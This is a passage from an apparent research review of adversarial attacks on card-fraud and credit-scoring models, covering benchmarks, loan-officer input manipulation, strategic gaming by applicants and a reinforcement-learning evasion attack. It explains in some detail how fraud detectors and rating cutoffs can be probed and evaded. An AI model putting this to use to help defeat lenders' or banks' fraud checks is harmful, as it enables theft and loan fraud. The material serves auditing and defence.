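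The main weakness is the prices, some of which are rough estimates from darknet markets and others admitted guesses, such as 1,000 dollars for a false diploma. The experiment also treats the full amount of a home loan as the borrower's gain, although the actual gain would depend on later checks and penalties. Kireev and colleagues avoided fields that depend on one another, so their attacker never has to recompute an instalment.

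### The same attack under four sets of rules

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to find out how much the handling of rules affects a test's verdict. It covers four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Share that are fraud or default |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% |
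| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% |

The three model families are a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The main comparison uses ten steps of CAPGD against the undefended neural network. Each field may change by at most 0.1 after rescaling, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numeric field.

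The benchmark applies the rules in four ways. In the unrestricted protocol, CAPGD runs without them, with its own repair step switched off. In the filtering protocol, a checker discards the invalid records from that same attack. In the repair protocol, the attack fixes the record after each step. The last protocol adds a mask, which keeps the attack from changing fields that the assumed attacker can't change.

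The table shows the average number of feasible flips over three runs. A feasible flip is a changed prediction on a record that obeys all the rules. The model's PR-AUC is in brackets.

| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.308) | (0.433) | (0.626) |
| Unrestricted | 3.7 (0.105) | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.005) |
| Filtering afterwards | 3.7 (0.306) | 0 (0.433) | 0 (0.626) |
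| Repair | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 93.7 (0.079) | 17.0 (0.440) |
| Repair and mask | 2,832.3 (0.105) | 4.3 (0.412) | 13.0 (0.501) |

On Lending Club, an auditor who ran the attack first and filtered out invalid records afterwards would have found about four successful attacks and a PR-AUC almost as good as before. Building the rules and the attacker's limits into the attack would have raised the number of successes to 2,832.3, with the same model and the same nominal size limit. Filtering afterwards measures how rarely an attack that ignores the rules produces valid records, which is little guide to what an attacker who follows them could do.

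The filtered PR-AUC is especially suspect. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the filter left no attacked records to score, yet the reported figures match the unattacked ones to three decimals. The benchmark probably scored the original records instead. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues do this openly and count each invalid record as a failed attack. This is fair for attacks designed to keep records valid, but it makes a model look safe when tested with attacks that aren't.

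CCFD served as a control. Its publishers had combined most of the original fields into anonymous variables, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them. Filtering changed nothing, as expected, and the attack flipped no predictions.

### Why the mask helped on one dataset and not on another

The mask, which limits the fields an attacker can change, cut feasible flips on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3 but raised them on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. The increase is surprising because having fewer fields to change should weaken the attack.

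Zeng and colleagues also report what share of all flips were feasible, so dividing the number of feasible flips by that share gives the total. On Lending Club the total was about 2,830 with or without the mask, because changing the borrower's own fields was enough to flip those predictions. The mask also made every record valid, whereas more than a quarter of the flips had broken some rule without it. The repair step there enforced only the instalment formula, so the mask probably worked by keeping the attack away from fields covered by the other rules, such as the bureau's account counts.

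On IEEE-CIS, the total fell from about 198 flips to about 4. Zeng and colleagues explain that most of the useful signal in this dataset comes from fields that the payment company or the bank controls, so a realistic attacker can't change them. This is limited reassurance for a bank, because Kireev and colleagues reversed 45.3% of correct decisions on the same dataset by altering two fields that are cheap to change.

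The size limit explains at least part of this disagreement. A model stores a category such as device type as a row of zeros with a single 1, and the repair step restores that form by setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. If no entry may move by more than 0.1, the original category keeps at least 0.9 and the others reach at most 0.1, so the repair always restores the original. The attacker in FraudBench can therefore never change a category, including device type, email domain and card type. The limit rules out a change that Kireev and colleagues priced at 10 cents, but lets the attacker change every unmasked number in the record.

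The two studies also trained different models and count success differently, so 4.3 flips and 45.3% aren't directly comparable. Still, the low count on IEEE-CIS is weak evidence that a thief would fail. Neither study combines linked fields with realistic prices, and an audit of a real payment model would need both.

### Rankings and defences

Zeng and colleagues compared model families using Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It works on both trees and neural networks. The table shows PR-AUC under attack, before and after filtering.

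| Dataset | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Unrestricted | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | Unrestricted | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unrestricted | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering moves the neural network from best to worst and XGBoost from worst to best. On Lending Club the ensemble overtakes XGBoost by a small margin, and on Sparkov the bottom two models swap places. The neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores with no attack. The filtered ranking therefore seems to reflect mostly how well the models do on ordinary data, while the unrestricted ranking includes damage from records that could never exist. A bank choosing a model would want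 the ranking under repair and masking, but the benchmark ran those protocols only with CAPGD, which can't attack XGBoost.

The choice of attack matters as well. On CCFD, XGBoost had the best score of the three models under Square Attack, 0.774. Under HopSkipJump, which needs only yes-or-no answers from the model, it scored 0.002. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes to the inputs, since the benchmark doesn't state a size limit for it, but the 0.774 still doesn't prove the model is robust.

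Zeng and colleagues then tested defences, using repair and masking wherever rules existed. Again the figures are PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (no rules) | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

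Adversarial training was the best defence on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, it raised the score under attack to about what the undefended model scored without an attack.

Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit. It did not help in any case. The attack moves values by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushes one past the limit. Clipping does change extreme values in unaltered records, and an unusually large payment is often what reveals a fraud.

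The ensemble did well on CCFD and very badly elsewhere. It scored 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, slightly below the 0.035 expected from a random ranking. Zeng and colleagues advise reading this column as a comparison between kinds of model, because the ensemble replaces the neural network rather than protecting it. The ensemble's trees also block a direct gradient attack, so its scores may come from a different kind of test.

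A bank can't assume that adversarial training will work on its own model just because it worked on the network in FraudBench. That network was trained on examples from the CAPGD attack and then tested against the same attack. *Tabular Bench* offers a harder test, because its models were trained on simpler attacks and then tested against CAA. On Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the share of defaulted loans that TabTransformer flagged under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, while precision on unaltered loans fell only slightly, from 31.4% to 29.3%. For VIME, the share rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%, and TabNet stopped flagging anyone during the training.

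The benchmark's small samples limit the conclusions that can be drawn from it. Zeng and colleagues drew 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. For CCFD this leaves roughly 5,700 payments, about ten of them fraudulent, so a single missed fraud can move the score noticeably. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, and the undefended CCFD score of 0.598 has a standard deviation of 0.262, so the differences between defences on CCFD could easily be noise. The Lending Club scores barely vary between seeds.

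The flip counts don't include the number of records attacked. The Lending Club test set should hold about 26,800 loans, so if the attack ran on all of them, 2,832 flips would be about 11%. Flips count in either direction, so some of the 2,832 may be sound loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, which no borrower would want. There is no baseline of random valid changes, so it is hard to tell how many flipped loans were simply close to the cutoff.

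Zeng and colleagues describe the 0.1 limit as a stress test and call for limits based on money and profit. The choice of limit affects both which attacks the benchmark can find and how expensive they are, as the device example shows.

### A truthful request for a smaller loan

Suppose the model puts the risk of default at 0.16 for the applicant who wants 10,000 dollars, and the lender's cutoff is 0.15. She has heard that smaller loans score better, so she asks for 8,000 dollars instead. The instalment falls to 265.71 dollars, the model's estimate falls to 0.14, and the lender approves the loan. The new record is feasible, and she can create it without lying. It reverses the decision but leaves her with 2,000 dollars less to use.

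Kireev and colleagues would count this as a successful attack. Many definitions require the correct answer to stay the same after the change, but theirs deliberately doesn't, because they consider an attacker who reaches her goal within her budget a threat whatever the correct answer has become. That is sensible for a thief who changes phones, since the payment is still fraudulent, but much less sensible for a loan, where the amount is part of what the lender is judging. Researchers in a neighbouring field, strategic classification, study people who adjust their behaviour to suit a model and don't treat them as adversaries.

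Whether the approval is a mistake depends on how the smaller loan changes her real risk. If she can spare 280 dollars a month, she can afford monthly payments of 265.71 but not 332.14, and the changed decision is correct. If she plans to borrow the other 2,000 elsewhere, her total debt is the same and the model has underestimated it, although every field on the form is true. Careful people may also have tended to ask for small loans in the past. The model would then treat a small request as a sign of carefulness, and she could improve her score by asking for less without being any more careful.

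The lender's records can't easily separate these cases, because they show how she repaid the loan she got, not how she would have repaid the one she gave up. Comparing her with similar people who borrowed 8,000 helps a little, but those people may have chosen the smaller sum for reasons that also made them more likely to repay. A lender could learn more by varying the loan size at random among applicants near the cutoff, but this costs money and few lenders would do it for an audit.

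A limit on the size of the change is useful here, because a tiny reduction in the loan amount hardly changes the borrower's finances. If it causes a large drop in the predicted risk, the model is almost certainly wrong. If the drop is also tiny and the borrower just crosses the cutoff, the flip shows only that the lender has to set a cutoff somewhere. An auditor should report how far the score moved, and should separate flips that rely on the loan amount or term from flips that rely on a false income. The feasible flips on Lending Club mix these together, so 2,832.3 is a count of valid records on which the model's decision changed, and an unknown number of those may be loans that the borrower would have repaid.

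## Lending models and what applicants report

To learn what applicants would do to get a better score, economists have paid people to fool a scoring rule and searched lenders' records for signs of misreporting. Public data on old loans can't show this, so the economists' findings are useful for checking whether researchers' laboratory attacks on loan data are realistic.

### Who can change which field

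Credit inputs differ in who can change them and in what would expose the change.

| Input | Where the lender gets it | How someone could change it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | The form, often typed in by a broker or loan officer | Overstate it | A payslip or bank statement, if the lender asks |
| Debts and living costs | The same form | Leave something out | The bureau's file for some debts, little for the rest |
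| Loan purpose | The same form | Choose another purpose | Usually nothing |
| Amount and term | The applicant's request | Ask for less money or more time | No check needed, since they become the contract |
| Card balance | The credit bureau | Pay it down, or move the debt elsewhere | The card issuer's records |
| Past repayments | The bureau or the bank | Repay on time for months | The creditors' records |
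| Phone use | An app on the phone | Call or text differently | The app's own measurements |

A debt the applicant leaves out is harder to catch than an inflated income, because a payslip can confirm an income but no document proves that a debt doesn't exist. Phone use is unusual in that the app's record is accurate even when a customer games the model by making extra calls.

Someone other than the borrower may also enter a false figure. A broker or loan officer who earns a fee on each completed loan gains from an approval and doesn't have to repay the loan.

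### Four attacks on Lending Club loans

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* trained three models on about 396,000 Lending Club loans: logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer (a network that learns how much weight to give each field based on the others). The attacks could change only fields that an applicant could plausibly influence: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

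The four attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear near the record, moves the record by the shortest step that would reach the approval line, and repeats until the decision changes. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. It resembles bad data more than fraud, and it made the models predict more defaults, which works against the applicant.

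All three models had an AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered loans, which fell to between 0.855 and 0.878 under the attacks. The share of later defaults that the transformer flagged fell more, from 75.9% on unaltered loans to 65.6% under FGSM and 50.5% under DeepFool.

The researchers then retrained each model on 80% ordinary records and 20% attacked ones. The table gives the transformer's AUC. FGSM and PGD share a column because their results match to three decimal places.

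| Attack used in training | No attack | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All four mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Protection was generally strongest against the attack used in training. Training against either FGSM or PGD, which both follow the gradient, protected almost as well against the other, but hardly at all against salt-and-pepper noise. The researchers recommend mixed training for a lender that doesn't know which attack to expect.

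The figure of 0.980 means the model ranked loans better under attack than without one. According to the researchers, FGSM and PGD shift the changeable fields by a fixed amount, and the retrained model learns to recognise the shift. The attack altered only loans that defaulted, so the shift marks them as defaults.

The logistic regression results show that the test was also easier than it looks. Every change FGSM makes lowers the risk predicted by the model it is attacking, so attacking a logistic model can't increase the share of defaulters that model catches. But the logistic model trained on FGSM caught 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered loans and 86.8% under FGSM. The altered records must therefore have come from an attack on another model, presumably the undefended one. An adaptive attack on the retrained model would probably do more damage.

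After retraining on FGSM examples, the transformer correctly classified 84.6% of unaltered loans, up from 82.4%, but it flagged only 68.4% of the defaults among them, down from 75.9%. Its AUC barely changed, so a lender could recover most of the lost detections by lowering the threshold for flagging a loan.

When the researchers repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American peer-to-peer lender, the pattern was similar but the models were much weaker. The neural network's AUC was 0.698 without an attack and 0.588 under FGSM. Training on FGSM raised the AUC under attack to 0.811. The Prosper result casts some doubt on the Lending Club result of 0.90, which is very high for consumer loans. The best method in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues averaged 0.764 over 14 datasets. Some field in the Lending Club file may reveal part of the outcome.

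None of the three models is a boosted tree, the type that many lenders use. FGSM and PGD could also make large changes, moving each number by up to a tenth of its range. The highest income in the raw file is $8.7 million. Even if removing outliers lowered that to $250,000, the attacks could change an income by about $25,000, when the file's median income is $64,000. The attacks also change income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, whereas FraudBench recomputed a loan's instalment whenever its amount changed. The researchers describe the attacks as stylised approximations that don't fully capture feasibility rules, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

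### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and co-workers (2016) and other researchers in strategic classification start from the incentives of an applicant who knows something about the lender's rule. She picks the record x that maximises

V · a(x) − c(x₀, x)

Here x₀ is the applicant's current record, V is the value of approval to her, a(x) is 1 if the lender approves record x and 0 if it refuses, and c is the cost of changing x₀ to x. If the lender would refuse x₀, she looks for the approvable record that costs least to reach and makes the change if it costs less than V. The profit-seeking attacker in Kireev and colleagues' work makes the same calculation.

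Suppose a lender refuses anyone who uses more than a third of their card limit. An applicant has a limit of 6,000 dollars and owes 2,400, or 40%, so she must reduce her balance to 2,000. Approval is worth 300 dollars to her.

She could borrow 400 dollars from her brother, pay it onto the card the day before she applies, and repay him later, which she counts as a cost of 20 dollars. Or she could work extra shifts for two months and pay off the 400 herself, which she counts as a cost of 150. Borrowing leaves her 280 dollars better off, compared with 150 for working, so she borrows from her brother.

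Whether the applicant borrowed or earned the money she used to pay down her balance, the bureau reports a balance of 2,000 dollars on a limit of 6,000, and a model that sees only that record cannot tell the two cases apart. If she borrowed it, she is gaming the model, because she still owes 2,400 dollars in total and is as likely to default as before. Paying with earned money is an improvement that the lender should welcome, because it reduces her total debt.

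The lender can influence her choice without changing the model's weights. Suppose it checks her balance on several dates over half a year. Her brother would have to wait months for his money, so she now puts the cost of borrowing from him at 200 dollars, which leaves her a gain of 100 dollars. The extra shifts still cost her 150 dollars, because the debt stays paid off, so working is now the better choice.

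Real behaviour is often harder to classify. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Someone who saves to qualify for a larger loan still has the savings, unless she withdraws them after getting the loan.

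### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Digital credit apps make small loans based on how people use their phones. At the time of the study, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that collected the same kind of data and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead.

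In some weeks the participants had no reason to change anything, which showed the researchers their normal behaviour. In others the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message sent, up to 250 shillings. From the responses the researchers estimated what each behaviour costs to change. They assumed that the cost grows with the square of the change:

c = ½α(x − x₀)²

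A person who earns β for each extra action will then change her behaviour by β/α, the point at which the cost of one more action equals the reward. For outgoing texts α was 0.035 cents, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls α was 0.591 cents, so the same reward should produce fewer than two extra calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

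People also differed in how easily they could game the app. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. These differences can change how people rank. If gaming shifted everyone's score equally, the ranking would stay the same and a lender could correct for the shift by moving the cutoff.

In the last stage, the app offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly ten dollars, if it classified them as high earners. Others had to be classified as intelligent, or as active on their phones. The researchers compared an ordinary rule, fitted to behaviour from the unrewarded weeks, with one designed to account for gaming. For the second rule, they predicted how people would respond to each possible set of weights and chose the weights that would work best after that response.

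For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, which by the formula should make people send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which should reduce texts by about three a week, and kept most of its weight on outgoing calls, which are expensive to fake.

The table shows the average size of the rules' errors in dollars. (The measure, root mean squared error, gives large mistakes extra weight.)

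| | Income, ordinary rule | Income, robust rule | All targets, ordinary rule | All targets, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule shown | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |
| Prediction for rule shown | 4.66 | 3.83 | 4.34 | 3.85 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's across all targets and 5% lower for income. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a hidden ordinary rule with a published robust one would raise error by about 8%, which Björkegren and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how much error transparency adds in this setting.

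The samples are small. The figures for a visible rule cover 252 person-weeks (one person's behaviour over one week) for the ordinary version and 216 for the robust one. For income, the counts are only 91 and 74. The income rule was also a poor predictor before anyone gamed it, explaining about 2% of the variation in what people earned. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to a score than about how well a robust credit model would work.

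Participants told only to look like high earners made an average of 6.6 fewer calls a week and sent 14.4 more texts, both changes in the wrong direction. Those who saw the rule made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. All four estimates are noisy enough that the true change could be zero, but applicants who have to guess what the model rewards may well change their behavior in the wrong way.

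Lenders usually rely on that ignorance and retrain the model from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach in an example chosen to make ordinary methods fail. The first rule performed very well until people responded to it, then very badly. Retraining on all past data took more than a thousand rounds to approach a stable rule. Retraining on only the latest data never settled, because the model kept switching between relying on the easily faked behaviour and discounting it. A lender that must explain its decisions to applicants also can't count on secrecy.

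### Loan officers who try again

The best evidence of people searching for a way past a real credit model concerns bank employees. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It automatically rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff. The officer couldn't overrule a rejection, but could change the inputs and request a new rating.

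Officers had a reason to do so because their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the loans they made and the terms of those loans, and defaults didn't reduce it. The bank checked documents for only a random sample of loans, and only after making them. Its main systems kept only the last attempt. One risk-management system, which officers generally didn't know about, stored every attempt.

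In one record, a customer who earned 1,900 euros a month and owed 23,000 wanted to borrow 4,000. The system refused because the rating was 12 and the cutoff was 11. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, and the rating became 11. The officer then corrected the debts to 19,000, and the system refused again. The officer put the debts back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

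The pattern held across the bank. While the cutoff was 14, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, and those first rated 15 averaged 3.23. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 without changing the officers' sales targets. The jump in attempts moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 1.93 for applications first rated 11 and 2.76 for those first rated 12. Ratings that initially failed the cutoff improved by 0.6 of a notch between the first and last attempts, while the others hardly changed.

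The improvement came from the part of the rating that combined income, costs, assets and debts. The scores based on the credit bureau, the customer's bank account and earlier loans did not change significantly. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on information the bank already held.

Some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections, but default rates suggest that others were not. If all had been honest, loans with the same final rating should have defaulted equally often however many attempts they took. Among loans that ended exactly at the old cutoff, 7.09% of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 12.15% of those with more than two. At the new cutoff, the figures were 7.83% and 10.11%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference away from the cutoff, where an officer had little to gain. Default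 rates were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when the officer had lowered the debts or costs entered for the applicant, which takes no paperwork.

The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Every officer in the study was paid by volume, so there is no data on what the same people would have done on a fixed salary. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) comes closer to showing this, using an experiment in which a bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from fixed pay to volume-based pay. The officers who were moved approved 31% more loans, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. They had discretion over approvals, whereas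 officers at the European bank did not and altered the rating model's inputs instead.

### Assets just above a round number

Most lenders have no log of repeated attempts, so researchers look for signs of misreporting in the figures applicants finally submit. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, compared how many mortgage applicants reported assets slightly above and slightly below round figures such as 100,000 dollars. If everyone told the truth, the two groups should be about the same size, but significantly more applicants reported assets slightly above.

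Those borrowers were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a group where 20% did so on average. Where the lender hadn't verified the assets, the gap was over 40 points. Some people who report assets above a round number really do own that much, so the figures include both honest and dishonest borrowers, and the dishonest ones may well have fallen behind more often than the figures suggest. However, a round number isn't a model's cutoff, and the borrowers may have been trying to impress a person rather than pass a model.

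*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) examined a large American mortgage bank's loans from 2004 to 2008 and found that low-documentation loans led to falsified borrower information. Loans from brokers also became delinquent more often than loans the bank made itself. Visible characteristics of the loans and borrowers accounted for over three quarters of that difference, so a model could have detected much of the extra risk.

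### How closely the attacks resemble real misreporting

Laboratory attacks could change applicants' income and debts, and loan officers changed both in practice. But the Lending Club study treated each field as either changeable or fixed, so it did not distinguish between fields that are easier or harder to falsify. Loan officers found it more tempting to enter a false debt than a false income because nobody would ask for a document to support the debt figure.

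DeepFool probably comes closest to what the officers did, because it stops as soon as the decision changes. Officers concentrated on applications that had just missed the cutoff and moved them just across it. If that comparison is right, the relevant defence result is the modest rise in the transformer's AUC under DeepFool, from 0.856 to 0.907 after DeepFool training. The much higher 0.980 is for an attack that changes only the records of defaulted loans, and by a fixed amount. However, the officers could make large changes to the inputs. The officer in the example more than halved the customer's debts.

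Officers also needed few tries, about three on average for applications that had just missed the cutoff, whereas the search of the Luxembourg overdraft model could use some 400,000 scores on a single request. The officers didn't need such a large search because they knew the customer and the product and could see the rating after each change. An applicant filling in a form at home lacks this knowledge and feedback, and may be more like the Kenyans who had to guess.

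The largest difference is in which loans are manipulated. In the Lending Club study, the gradient attacks altered only loans that would default, so a retrained model could treat any sign of alteration as a sign of default. At the European bank, nearly 88% of the loans that reached the old cutoff after more than two attempts had not defaulted a year later. A model that learned to reject every application that looked altered would turn away many people who would have repaid.

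No researchers in these studies attacked a lender's model in the laboratory and then observed what real applicants did to the same model. The Kenyan experiment comes closest, because the researchers predicted each rule's error before measuring it. They correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better once people could see it, but they got the size of the errors wrong. For the ordinary income rule, they predicted an error of $4.66 and measured $3.87. Across all targets, they predicted $4.34 and measured $4.93.

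An auditor who can't run an experiment could ask people who know the customers. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from economists to online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. The implied costs were generally too low, which is the safer error for a defender.

A bank may already have better data in its own scoring logs. The European bank's risk-management system had stored all 442,255 scoring attempts, including every changed figure, but the bank had rarely looked at them. An auditor with such a log could use what the bank's staff had actually done to decide which fields a test should change, by how much, and how many queries to allow.

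## Fraud models and attackers who learn from each attempt

The loan officers who retyped a customer's debts saw a new rating each time and lost nothing when it was bad, but a card thief loses something with each failed attempt. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on card-fraud detectors designed around this difference. Most research on adversarial attacks ignores the difference because the field grew out of work on images.

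### Every probe is a fraud

A card thief tests a fraud model by making payments on stolen cards, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can test thousands of altered pictures and submit only the best one. If the bank blocks a payment, it may block the card too. A payment that goes through is already a theft, so the thief wants to earn money from the first attempt as well as learn from it. The thief therefore has to choose between trying a new kind of payment, which may teach them something, and repeating one that worked to make money now. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation tradeoff.

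The thief also sees less of the model's input. A bank's model may use the card's average spending over the past month or the number of recent frauds at a shop's terminal, and a thief who has only the card details knows neither. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that a fraudulent payment doesn't need to look normal to a person, because they assume a bank's staff can inspect only about 1% of each month's transactions. If the model gives a strange payment a low score, staff never see it. Cartella and colleagues took the opposite view. They designed their attacks to avoid changing the fields that investigators check most often, and altered up to 64% fewer of these fields than standard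 attacks did. Each view seems right for some payments. In Cartella and colleagues' live test, the system accepted only a few of the altered frauds without a human check, so appearance can still matter when the model scores a payment as doubtful.

How many doubtful payments reach a person depends on what a check costs. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production at Amazon. It passes an order of price v if the estimated probability of fraud is below

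1 − (v·d − c) / (v·(m + d) + f)

Here m is the profit margin, d is the share of the price lost on a fraud, c is the cost of an investigation and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer. Suppose m is 0.1, d is 0.9, c is $5 and f is $20. A $500 order then passes if its fraud probability is below 14%, and a $50 order passes if it is below 43%. Nobody looks at a fairly suspicious small order, because checking it would cost more than it saves on average. Butler and colleagues report that fraudsters "poke" around a system looking for holes, and that a pattern of fraud can emerge close to the line between passing and investigating.

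### Learning while losing cards

Suppose a thief has 100 stolen cards and uses each one once. At first 20% of the payments succeed. After 30 attempts the thief has learned enough to succeed 80% of the time. The expected number of successes is

30 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.8 = 6 + 56 = 62

Without any learning it would be 20. Now suppose the bank updates its model after the fiftieth attempt, and what the thief has learned stops working:

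30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 6 + 16 + 10 = 32

A thief who can learn the new model in another 30 attempts gets 44. If the bank updated every 30 attempts, the thief would never get past the 20% stage and would get only 20. An update therefore protects the bank only if it comes quickly relative to how fast the thief learns. A bank that updates once a quarter may be too slow for a thief who can try 30 cards in an afternoon.

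The thief also can't learn reliably from approvals. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that an investigator may block the card after the payment has gone through. If the thief needs 20 more attempts to find out which approvals were followed by a block, the high success rate starts at attempt 51 instead of 31, and the total falls from 62 to 50 even if the bank never updates its model.

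FraudFox is designed to counter fraudsters who learn from each attempt. It combines the scores of several fraud detectors and adjusts the weight of each as Amazon learns which orders were fraudulent. Recent orders count for more than old ones. Orders near the line between passing and investigating also count for more, because Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to gather there, and an order's influence shrinks exponentially with its distance from the line. They report lower fraud losses after Amazon introduced FraudFox, though the comparison is the company's own. Because the weights keep changing, the model an auditor tested soon differs from the one in use.

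### A program that learns which payments pass

FRAUD-RLA learns from approvals and refusals alone. The researchers divide the fields of a payment into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The attacker controls x_c, such as the amount, and knows but can't change x_k, such as the card number. The attacker doesn't know x_u, which includes the card's history.

In each round, a small neural network takes the known fields as input and produces a probability distribution over possible values for the controllable ones. The program picks values from this distribution, and the detector classifies the whole payment, including the hidden fields. The program receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't. After each batch of results, training shifts the distribution towards the choices that were rewarded. This method, called reinforcement learning, needs no copy of the bank's model and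 no past payments.

Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA against a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected any payment with a value among the 10% most extreme in the training data. They used simulated card payments, the anonymised European payments that FraudBench also used, and artificial clusters of points. For comparison, they ran a mimicry attack, which fits a simple statistical model to genuine payments and uses it to generate the fields the attacker controls. The mimicry attack had at least 1,000 past payments to learn from, while FRAUD-RLA had none.

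The table gives the share of attempts that passed. For FRAUD-RLA, each figure is an average over all attempts up to that point.

| Payments and detector | Outside the attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | Nothing | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Simulated, forest | Customer and terminal history, both hidden | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
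| Simulated, network | Nothing | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Simulated, network | Customer and terminal history, both hidden | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| European, forest | 75% of fields, most of them hidden | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| European, network | 75% of fields, most of them hidden | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The rows with hidden history come closest to a real thief's position. On the simulated payments, the forest and the network caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 82% and 81%. Under attack by FRAUD-RLA, the network let 97% through and the forest 28%. A bank that compared them only on ordinary frauds would have had little reason to prefer the forest. Mimicry got 26% past the forest, almost as many as FRAUD-RLA, and the forest missed 18% of frauds even without an attack.

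Oddly, the network was easier to fool when the attacker controlled fewer fields. When the attacker's program can't set the history fields, it has fewer values to choose, so it probably has less to learn.

The averages don't show how many refusals the program received while it was learning. When the program controlled every field, the forest refused about 255 of its first 300 payments. The program succeeded on about 88% of the last 3,000, but a thief who lost a card with every refusal would need a large supply of cards to get that far. The network with hidden history refused only about 60 of the first 300.

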